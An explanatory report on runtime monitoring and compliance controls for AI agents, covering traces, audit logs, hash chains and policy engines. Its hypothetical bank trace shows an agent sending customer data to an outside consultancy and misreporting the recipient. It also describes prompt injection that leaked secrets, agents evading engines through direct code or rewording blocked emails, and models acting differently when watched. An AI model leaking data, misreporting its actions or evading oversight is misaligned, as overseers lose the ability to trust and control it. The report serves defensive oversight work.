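# Monitoring AI agents in operation and building their oversight into existing compliance work

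## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent at work, and what is compliance work?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, usually through software tools. It might look up an order, change a line of code or answer a customer's email, often without anyone approving each step. Runtime monitoring means observing an agent's actions in real use, either before they take effect or soon afterwards. Compliance work is an organisation's routine for turning laws, contracts and its own policies into specific safeguards, keeping records that show they operate, and repairing any that fail.

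Banks, hospitals and software companies had compliance and security teams long before they had AI agents. Once an agent starts to handle customer records, those teams become responsible for dealing with its mistakes. Monitoring is useful to them only if its findings reach someone who can act on them and that person then does something differently.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out requests that the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt, which contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies either with a final message for the user or with a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such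 as query a database or send an email. If the reply is a tool call, the surrounding program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a program. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three now pass. Nobody set the order of these steps in advance. The edit depended on what was in the files, which Claude had to read first.

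A bank might give its lending staff an agent with tools for reading customer records, writing reports and sending email. A loan officer asks it to summarize overdue business loans and send the summary to the regional manager. The agent queries the records, drafts the report and emails it. It has permission for each step, but whether the combined result is acceptable depends on whose records went into the report and who received it.

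Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) base their argument in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* on a very similar case. Reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the organisation may leak data, and checking either step alone would not reveal the leak. What an agent reads in one step can also affect what it does next. An attacker may hide instructions in a support ticket, and an agent that opens the ticket may follow them. For both reasons, people who monitor agents need the trace, the ordered record of what an agent received, decided and did in one task.

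Long tasks bring a further problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As the conversation grows, the surrounding program summarises the older parts, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. If the loan officer typed "don't send this outside the bank" at the start, that instruction could be gone by the time the agent writes the email. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the program includes with every request.

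### Why testing before release is not enough

Most business software does the same thing every time it gets the same input. But language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change the output even when a developer turns the randomness off. When an agent takes a different step early on, it gets different results back, which alters its next choice.

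Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat a task and how that variation relates to accuracy. He gave 200 questions to agents built on four models and ran each question ten times per model, for 8,000 runs in all. Although the agents had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a document and submitting an answer, they took on average between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Agents were right on 82 to 87% of questions where they used one or two sequences, and on 41 to 65% where they used four or more, though harder questions explain part of that gap. On 5.5 to 10% of the questions, the agents acted consistently but still mostly got the answer wrong.

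Answering trivia questions is some way from handling bank records. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used tools closer to office work, including contacts, calendars and email. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan scored each pair of runs in two ways:

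- The score for tool order counts the changes needed to turn one run's sequence of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer run and subtracts the result from one. Two four-step runs that differ at one step score 0.75. The average was 0.87.
- The score for arguments, meaning the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, is the number of details two runs share divided by the number of distinct details in both. The average was 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 when the request was vague.

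Yagubyan considers the variation in tool arguments benign because it did not predict whether a task succeeded. Much of it was in wording and date formats. A compliance officer has reason to be more cautious, because the arguments also include the recipient of an email and the customer whose record the agent opens. Checking only the order in which the agent used its tools would not detect a report sent to the wrong person.

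Those two experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Their score for consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, including the newest. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which the researchers say complicates compliance auditing. In a simulated customer-service job, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but a bank still cannot tell from a successful trial what the next run will do.

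Steady behaviour on one task also doesn't reliably carry over to another. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), the open model Llama-405B had a consistency score of 0.348 among runs of the same task and 0.071 overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no gap, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that for an agent "there is no single behavior to verify" before release. Besides randomness, their reasons are that agents can choose their tools, tasks vary in length, some agents can write themselves new tools, and agents pass work to one another. Their paper contains no experiments, but the repeated-run results support its starting point.

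### Testing, enforcement and review

Testing before release can still show that an agent is too unreliable to use at all. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage. They want such tests to complement monitoring.

Enforcement means stopping, changing or escalating an action before it takes effect. It happens during the task, after the model requests a tool call and before the program runs it. Anthropic's software lets developers insert code at this point that can block the call. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against written rules, can do the same. The bank's engine might refuse any email to an outside address once the agent has opened a customer record. What the agent does after a block also needs monitoring. According to Anthropic, Claude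 receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can lead an agent to take an approach nobody anticipated.

Review happens after the agent acts. People or an automated reviewer (a model or classifier) read the traces and flag what looks wrong. Review comes too late to stop an email from being sent, but it can cover a whole task and compare hundreds of tasks. By comparing tasks, a bank might notice that its agent opens more customer records each month to produce the same report. A good review also leads to new rules for the policy engine and new cases for the next round of tests.

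### The compliance cycle

Compliance work starts from a rule. For example, Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that cover agents in all financial institutions and take effect in stages in 2027 and 2028, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Rules often describe an outcome, such as keeping customer data confidential, and each firm has to work out how to achieve it.

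The firm responds with a control, which is a specific safeguard with an owner and a way to show that it operates. For example, the bank's mail system might hold every message from the agent to an outside address until a supervisor releases it, with the head of lending operations answerable for this. An instruction such as "Staff should use the agent with care" is not a control, because nobody could show whether it had operated.

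A control has to leave evidence, meaning records that show an auditor or regulator it operated. Here the evidence would be a list of the held messages, with the time of each decision and the name of the supervisor who made it.

An auditor then asks whether the control would satisfy the rule if it worked as described, and whether it did work that way for the whole period. To answer the second question, the auditor might pick 40 outgoing messages from one quarter and trace each back through the records. All 40 could be in order, and the auditor could still find that the reporting tool saves a copy of every report in a folder that an outside contractor can open. In that case, customer data left the bank even though the control worked as designed.

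The last step in the cycle is correction. Someone changes the folder's permissions by an agreed date, the bank rewrites the control to cover stored reports as well as email, and the auditor later checks the changes.

Agents make one part of this routine especially difficult. When auditors examine ordinary software, they can often let one test stand for thousands of transactions, because a program that calculated one interest payment correctly will calculate the others the same way until somebody changes it. They cannot draw that inference from an agent's past behaviour, but they can draw it from a test of the hold on outgoing mail, which is ordinary software. This is a strong reason to put a control outside the agent instead of relying on an instruction in its prompt. As Kaptein and colleagues stress, such an instruction makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.

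The oversight cycle can also be a formality that produces the required records without changing what agents do or what people decide. A supervisor who releases every message within two seconds, for example, leaves much the same records as one who reads them.

### Who does what

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a widely used scheme for dividing this work, the Three Lines Model. It last revised the model on 8 July 2026 in its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the division. Managers who run the daily business own its risks and operate the controls. Risk specialists advise, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal audit gives an independent judgement on the whole and takes no management decisions.

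In the bank, the head of lending operations is the agent's business owner. That person decides what the agent is for and which tools it gets, and answers for the results. The compliance team works out what the rules require, helps design the controls and checks the evidence. It needs to be independent enough of the lending department to object.

The security operations centre receives security alerts, investigates them and responds. Firms place it differently within the three lines because it runs defences day to day but often sits within a specialist security department. Its analysts may be the first to learn that the agent has read 4,000 customer records overnight, and they can suspend its account. They probably cannot tell whether a lending report needed 4,000 records, so they have to ask the business owner. The compliance team has to judge whether the bank must notify a regulator.

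Internal audit later examines why the existing controls did not prevent it. Its independence depends on not having built those controls. The IIA accepts that a chief audit executive sometimes also does the specialists' work, but only with safeguards for the audit team's independence.

### What practitioners find difficult

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed how people monitor AI systems after release and what difficulties they face. It published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial working operation, and covers AI systems in general, including agents.

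The material came from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers that had appeared by June 2025. The workshops drew 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 people from a NIST consortium. These figures total 216, but the document elsewhere says there were over 250 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme into six categories of monitoring, and a question about the bank's agent could arise under each.

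| Category | What it measures | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the loan totals in the reports still correct? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily across its infrastructure | Does the agent stall when the records database is slow? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of its output | Do loan officers check the reports or just forward them? |
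| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can text in a customer record redirect the agent? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Did each outside email go through the required hold? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Do the reports lead the bank to treat some groups of borrowers worse? |

Compliance and operational monitoring received less attention than the other categories, both at the workshops and in the papers. The difficulties people raised about compliance were mostly about what to monitor, and less often about how to monitor it. They mentioned the large and changing body of rules, and said that many organisations do not check whether users break their terms of service.

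Other complaints applied to every category. Participants wanted monitoring standards and vetted tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said, and another did not know what the plan was once an anomaly was found. Companies cannot see inside the models they buy or follow what outside applications do with their data, and some employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer never sees. Logs are scattered across systems, and collecting more of them costs money and may expose private information. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as systems spread, and qualified staff are hard to find. Several participants described incentives that work against oversight, such as pressure to release products quickly and the lack of reward for reporting incidents. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a model may behave differently when observed,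 which would undermine both monitoring and testing.

This catalogue lists problems that informed people raised, but it does not measure how common or serious each one is. It also draws on workshops and papers from mid-2025 or earlier, so it reflects little of what organisations have since learned from running agents.

One participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question. The compliance cycle suggests, as a working answer, that monitoring examines what the agent does and an audit examines whether the monitoring and the other controls worked. Another participant raised the harder question of why anyone should trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

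## What has to be recorded about an agent?

An organisation needs a list of its agents to monitor them and to work out coverage, the share of all agent activity that it monitors. Suppose the bank records every action of the 12 agents it knows about, while its staff run another 30 that nobody has reported. Its records would look complete even though they omit most of its agents.

### Finding the agents

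Some agents start as formal projects, and the project team can add them to the list. Others are less visible, as when an employee connects an AI assistant to a work calendar or a supplier adds an agent to software the bank already uses.

Security teams can search for such agents in records they already keep. Network records show which computers contact the companies that sell access to language models. This traffic may come from a person using a chatbot, so it does not prove that an agent is running. Identity records list accounts, access keys and the permissions that employees have given to outside applications. An account that opens hundreds of loan files at 3 a.m. every day probably belongs to a program. Usage records, such as bills from model companies and activity logs from business software, can reveal an agent that runs on a supplier's servers and never contacts a model from inside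 the bank. None of these sources would show an employee typing bank data into a personal account on a personal phone.

Each agent found needs an inventory entry that records its identifier, purpose, owner, model, supplier, tools and permissions, and the location of its traces. China may extend registration beyond the individual firm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese government guide that calls for a central register of agents, including their developers, capabilities and compliance certificates. Their report on managing the risks of agents is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities.

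### An identity and an owner for each agent

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use the account of the person it works for. But if a loan officer's agent opened 4,000 customer files overnight, the database would show that the officer had opened them, and an investigator could not tell the officer's actions from the agent's.

Bengio and colleagues recommend that every agent have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials should cover only specified permissions, expire after a set time and be impossible for the agent to pass on. They also cite the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards and wants agents to act explicitly "on behalf of" a user, so that the record shows both the agent and the user. If the agent has its own account, the security operations centre can also suspend it without locking out the loan officer.

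An agent may start several helper agents that exist for only a few seconds. A permanent account for each would be impractical, so they need temporary credentials, and the trace has to show which agent started them. An agent may also keep working after its user logs off, so the organisation must decide whether the agent's permissions end at that point or need renewal.

An identifier shows which agent acted, but the inventory also has to name the agent's current owner. If the head of lending operations moves to another job and nobody updates the entry, the next alert goes to someone who can no longer change or stop the agent.

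### The fields of a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Every span has a start time, an end time, an identifier and, normally, the identifier of the span that started it. Investigators can use these links to rebuild a run as a tree. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, describes the usual tree as having a span for the whole agent run at the top and spans for the model and tool calls below it.

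Two documents define most of the fields: OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers model and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers whole runs. As of April 2026, the main fields were these:

| Field | Span | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | All | Required |
| Type of error | All | Required after a failure |
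| Agent's identifier, name and version | Agent run | Required if available |
| Conversation identifier | Agent run, model call | Required if available |
| Model requested | Agent run, model call | Required if available |
| Model that answered | Agent run, model call | Recommended |
| Amount of text read and written | Agent run, model call | Recommended |
| Reason the model stopped | Agent run, model call | Recommended |
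| Tool's name and the call's identifier | Tool call | Recommended |
| Tool's arguments and result | Tool call | Off by default |
| Instructions, prompts and replies | Agent run, model call | Off by default |

The model that answers can differ from the one requested, for instance when a general model name points to a particular dated version. An investigator who wants to reproduce a failure needs to know which version answered.

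The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Field names may still change, and a dashboard that uses an old name can show zero without reporting an error.

### A trace from the bank

Suppose the bank has switched on the recording of prompts, replies, tool arguments and results when the loan officer asks for the overdue-loan summary to go to the regional manager. The span for the whole run identifies the agent as version 3.2 of the reporting agent, working for loan officer 207. Below it are six steps:

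| Step | Time | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:01–09:14:04 | Model call | Model requests a loan query |
| 2 | 09:14:04–09:14:06 | Tool call: loan query | Arguments: business loans over 30 days late. Result: 212 records, with a link to a stored copy |
| 3 | 09:14:06–09:14:31 | Model call | Model writes the report and requests an email |
| 4 | 09:14:31–09:21:34 | Approval hold | Supervisor 31 releases the message |
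| 5 | 09:21:34–09:21:35 | Tool call: send email | Argument: recipient at an outside consultancy. Result: sent |
| 6 | 09:21:36–09:21:39 | Model call | Model tells the officer that the regional manager has the report |

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The report went to a consultancy, but the agent told the loan officer otherwise. To find out why, an investigator could search the stored copy of the loan records for text that might have redirected the agent.

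Without the recipient field in step 5, the investigator would have two conflicting clues. The hold suggests an outside recipient, because the bank's mail system holds only messages to outside addresses, but the agent's final message names the regional manager. The bank could not tell who has the 212 borrowers' data or whom to ask to delete it.

The recipient is a tool argument, so a system on default settings would not record it. In Yagubyan's experiments, agents varied their arguments more than the order of their tools, so the default trace omits the more variable of the two.

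The bank had to add some fields because OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* reference list, as it stood in late November 2026, had no standard ones for an agent's owner, its permissions or a human approval. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, treats permission information as a separate item that a log may or may not contain, so a log can identify which agent acted without showing whether it was allowed to.

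### Five conditions for a defensible audit

A trace can be long and detailed and still not settle the question an auditor asks. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record has to meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict:

- Action recoverability means that the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for an email without its recipient falls short.
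- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. If the policy engine blocked a first email and the agent reworded it until it passed, an auditor needs to see both attempts.
- Policy checkability means that the record holds every field needed to decide whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that an investigator can follow an action back through the tools and agents involved to the person who started the task.
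- Evidence integrity means that nobody can change the record without leaving signs of it.

Nian and colleagues define measures for each condition. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. A second is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. In the bank's trace, the relevant actions are the query, the supervisor's release and the email. Suppose an investigator needs four fields for each, and only the email's recipient is missing. The first measure is 100%, and the second is (4/4 + 4/4 + 3/4) ÷ 3, or about 92%.

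Those are high scores, but the bank still cannot tell whether the agent obeyed a rule that reports may go only to regional managers. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. They prove that if no relevant entry contains a field that the rule requires, the rule stays undecidable however many events the system logs. It therefore makes sense to start from the rules and work out which fields to record. Their method covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as a requirement for prior approval. It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They also give no guidance on what scores are good enough.

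Their evidence that existing agents fall short is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects with a program that inspects source code without running it. The program reported 617 security weaknesses and rated 269 critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64% of the findings. The scan did not measure the agents' records, though software with such weaknesses may well produce poor ones. The total may also be too high, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

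Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, recorded the tool's name, arguments and output, along with the time and its own decision. These records included the agent that made each call but often not the whole chain of agents and people behind it. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

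Nian and colleagues built all the tools used for these measurements and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Detecting changes to the record

An employee who wanted to hide the bank's leak might edit step 5 so that it named the regional manager. A hash chain can expose that edit. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, and changing even one character gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

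*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. After the edit, the code for step 5 no longer matches its content. If the employee recalculates the code for step 5, the code for step 6 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone with full access to the log could recalculate all the later codes, so the bank has to keep copies of recent codes where that person cannot reach them, or sign entries with a key that person does not have. On the four-level scale that Nian and colleagues use, a record with no protection is at level 0, a log that only accepts additions is at level 1, a hash chain is at level 2 and a signed record is at level 3. Only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed offered any such protection.

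Commercial products are starting to add hashes to agents' traces. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's platform, which does this for OpenTelemetry traces and assembles them into evidence for particular articles of the EU's AI Act.

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the system protected them, but not that the entries were true when written or that every event was recorded. If the agent sent a second email through a tool that was not connected to the log, every code would still match. Signing an old log also does not rule out changes made before the signature.

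The bank needs a second record from a different source to find events missing from its traces. Wang and colleagues distinguish between logging inside an agent's software and logging at its boundaries, such as the gateway through which it reaches its tools. The bank could compare its traces with the mail server's own log. If the server lists 61 messages from the agent's account in a week and the traces contain 58, the traces are missing three. This works only if the agent has its own account.

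An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry pointed out in a blog post of 10 November 2026. An agent's software can send a regular signal even when idle, so that a missing signal raises an alarm.

### Storage, privacy and retention

A trace that stores every prompt in full takes up much more space than the conversation itself, because each model call resends the conversation so far and the trace saves the early text many times. If each step of a 100-step task adds 2,000 words, the conversation is 200,000 words long, but the stored prompts total about 10 million words. Storing each addition only once avoids most of this duplication.

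Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to show that a database has become slow, but it is much less useful to an investigator who needs one particular trace. An auditor also cannot test a control on a transaction whose trace the system discarded.

Privacy is the harder problem because a trace of the reporting agent contains customers' debts. The log becomes a second copy of the loan database, and engineers who have no access to the database may be able to read it. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that attackers can target the logs themselves.

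OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default for these reasons. Developers can choose to record it in the spans, which suits testing or storage that already meets privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference in the span. The bank's engineers could then see that an email took one second to send, while only investigators could open the report. In April 2026 the conventions did not yet define a common way to write these references.

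European data protection law also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues mention selective recording, redaction and encryption as possible ways to reconcile this requirement with detailed audit records, but they do not establish which would preserve enough detail.

Records also have to be deleted eventually, though some laws set a minimum time for keeping them. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to build the chain from hashes of the content and store the content elsewhere, so that the bank can delete a report while the chain remains valid. The bank should add a random value to the content before hashing it and delete that value along with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess an account number and check the guess against the hash. After the deletion, the bank can still show that an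 email existed, but it can no longer check any rule that depends on the recipient. Auditors therefore have to make any checks that need the content before the retention period ends.

### Traces that cross organisations

Suppose the bank's reporting agent asks a credit-rating company's agent about a borrower. The trace can continue inside the rating company's system if that system accepts the bank's conversation identifier and sends back its own spans, as Honeycomb, a monitoring company, explains for tool calls. Otherwise the bank sees only the question and the answer, so it would not know whether the rating company passed the borrower's details to a third agent.

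Bengio and colleagues say that whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents should keep the joint trail coherent. When two companies each run their own coordinating software, they need a contract that sets which identifiers they exchange and who may see which spans. Nian and colleagues list it as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the trace and none may see the whole.

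Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example after someone has pasted it into an email. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an investigator with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21 and 24%, compared with 0 to 4% for other methods. An accuracy of 21 to 24% is too low to settle who was responsible for a leak, and the method cannot restore a missing field such as an email's recipient.

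## How can rules be enforced while an agent is acting?

The bank's trace shows that a loan report went to an outside consultancy, but only after the email has gone. Organisations use four main methods to prevent such actions, or at least make them less likely.

| Method | What it can prevent at the bank | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing for certain, though it makes a leak less likely | An email that the model requests anyway |
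| Access permissions | Any use of a tool or database outside the agent's permissions | Misuse of the tools that the agent needs for its job |
| Content filter | An email that contains an account number | A leak in harmless-looking words |
| Policy engine | An outside email after the agent has read customer records | Actions that bypass the engine, and harm that no written rule describes |

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whether an agent under attack would obey an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. The agent, built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, could read classified files and send email. They asked it to summarise an outside document that contained hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an attacker. The agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a policy engine in place, it never sent them, and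 it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are too few to estimate a leak rate, but they show that an instruction alone can fail to prevent a leak.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the reporting agent needs to read loan records and send email, which is all a leak requires. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured how many attacks permissions could rule out. For each task, a model listed the permitted tools. The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely, and checked whether those tools were enough for the attacker's goal. The lists ruled out 83 to 87% of 949 attacks on short office tasks, because many of those attacks needed a tool that the task did not. They ruled out only 32% of 212 attacks that used the task's own tools. Sapien, the researchers' policy engine at Google, also checks the order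 and details of tool calls, and it ruled out 93 to 95% of the first set of attacks and 65% of the second.

Content filters examine one message at a time. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested a filter that blocks any tool call containing sensitive details, such as a government ID number. The filter stopped 98% of harmless requests to an agent that opens bank accounts, because opening an account requires those details. Every attempt to send marketing without consent got through, because nothing in the message was sensitive enough to trigger the filter.

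A policy engine works only if every action has to pass through it. An agent that chooses when to call the engine can skip the call, and an agent that can run code might write a program that contacts the mail server directly. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend limiting agents' ability to run code, or confining that code to an environment that the engine covers. They also want agents to stop when the engine is unavailable, rather than continue unchecked.

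### Violations that belong to a sequence

A leak can consist of steps that are each allowed, so a rule against it has to refer to what the agent did earlier. Palumbo and colleagues write such rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. Their main example is a single line:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The engine blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. To track these dependencies, the engine keeps a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the label for sensitive data spreads in the same way.

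Suppose the bank's agent opens a support ticket from a stranger, reads the loan records, drafts a report and asks to email it to an outside address. The ticket is labeled untrusted and the records are labeled sensitive. The report inherits both labels, and so does the email, so the engine blocks it. If the agent had read only the ticket and a public table of interest rates, the engine would allow the email.

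The graph conservatively treats each reply from the model as depending on the whole conversation the model received. As a result, once the ticket and the records are both in the conversation, the engine would block even a note to an outside caterer about lunch.

Sapien instead uses a model to generate a policy for each request. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the supplier Acme, the policy might require the agent to list the invoices first, and then permit one payment to Acme for the amount on the invoice. That model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text that an attacker has planted in a ticket or web page cannot normally influence the policy.

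### A general formula, with numbers

Kaptein and colleagues put rules of this kind into a general form. Each policy *j* is a function:

*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- *A* is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- *P*ᵢ is the path so far, meaning the first *i* steps of the trace.
- *s* is the proposed action, such as an email with its recipient and text.
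- Σ is the organisational state, a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents.

Each policy returns the probability that an action would violate it. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. In practice, most policies return only 0 or 1. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has opened and whether a supervisor has approved the task, instead of rereading the whole trace at each step.

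The engine combines the policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ)

This formula is exact only if the possible violations are independent. If the same fact triggers two policies, the formula counts it twice.

Kaptein and colleagues want an organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a set limit. They note that the cost of each violation would be easy to add, but do not develop the idea. With those costs, the bank can compare the expected loss from a single action with the value of that action.

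Suppose that a legitimate report is worth $200 to the bank and a leak costs it $10,000. Escalating an email to a supervisor costs $20. The supervisor releases every legitimate email and stops nine leaks out of ten, which is an assumption about human approval that real reviewers may not meet. The expected value of each choice is then:

- Allow: (1 − *v*) × 200 − *v* × 10,000
- Escalate: (1 − *v*) × 200 − *v* × 0.1 × 10,000 − 20
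- Block: 0

The bank has one policy about customer data and another about recipients. All the scores here are invented.

| Recipient | Policy scores | *v* | Allow | Escalate | Block | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional manager | 0.001 and 0 | 0.001 | $190 | $179 | $0 | Allow |
| The bank's outside auditor | 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.049 | −$304 | $121 | $0 | Escalate |
| Unknown consultancy | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.37 | −$3,574 | −$264 | $0 | Block |

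With these costs, escalation is the best choice when *v* lies between about 0.2% and 15%. The result depends heavily on the scores. If the true probability for the auditor's email were 20% instead of 4.9%, the bank should block it. Kaptein and colleagues call calibrating the scores the central open problem, because it would take many traces in which people have marked the real violations, and nobody yet has enough of them. An uncalibrated score of 0.3 may mean only that someone considers the matter fairly serious, and multiplying it by $10,000 then gives a meaningless figure.

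Adding policies also raises the combined score. If twenty policies each return 0.02, *v* is 0.33, which is well into the range for blocking, although a single policy returning 0.02 would lead only to escalation.

Kaptein and Khan, two of the paper's three authors, are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. The paper uses that engine as its example and has no experiments. The engine currently treats its scores as severity ratings.

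### Rules that span several agents

A bank that advises companies on takeovers and also trades shares must keep an information barrier between the two businesses. Suppose an advisory agent reads a file about a pending takeover and then asks a trading agent about the bank's holdings in the target company. The trading agent has permission to answer, and does. The advisory agent now holds information from both sides of the barrier, although neither agent has broken its own rules. The request might also reveal to the trading side which company is involved.

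The organisational state Σ lets the engine stop this. When the advisory agent opens the takeover file, the engine records that this agent has seen information from one side of the barrier. When the agent then tries to contact the trading agent, the barrier policy returns 1 and the engine blocks the request. This works only if the record is up to date. In Kyvvu's engine, updates can take a moment to reach every part of the system, so the engine may miss a violation when many agents act at once. Making every check wait for the latest update would slow the agents down.

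In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) of the software company Atlassian measured how often agents cause violations of this type. They wrote 200 office scenarios, 160 of which led towards a violation, and told each agent only its own department's rules. In a typical case, a research agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan, and a marketing agent puts the news in an email to customers without knowing the name is confidential. The eight models they tested committed between 14% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 98% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the possible violations. Newer models may do better, but some of the problem would remain. Wu and Gong prove that a check with access to only one department's information cannot reliably detect such violations, because a harmless sequence of actions could look exactly the same from that department.

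Summaries add to the difficulty because, after two rewrites, a fix to Titan's login system might become "improved login security", which no keyword filter would flag. Wu and Gong's engine therefore labels data when it leaves a department, and the label stays on through every rewrite. Before an email goes out, the engine queries the department the data came from and gets back only a yes or no. The engine's detection rate was 96%, compared with 48% for a keyword filter. However, the keyword filter raised no false alarms, while the published figures imply that the engine wrongly blocked about 11 of the 40 harmless scenarios.

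A shared record can also contain mistakes. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines what happens when agents disagree about facts, here about software vulnerabilities. When each new report overwrote the last, the system wrongly authorised an action in two to four of 12 cases, depending only on the order the reports arrived in. A majority vote on each fact led to one wrong authorisation. The safest method kept the disagreement on record and acted only if every way of resolving it led to the same action. It made no wrong authorisations but reached a decision in 71% of cases, compared with 83% for the vote. Twelve cases is a very small sample, but the effect of arrival order is a clear design fault that a bank could check for in its own system.

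*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupted data in a shared memory can spread between agents faster than checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts the memory.

### Checking data-protection duties

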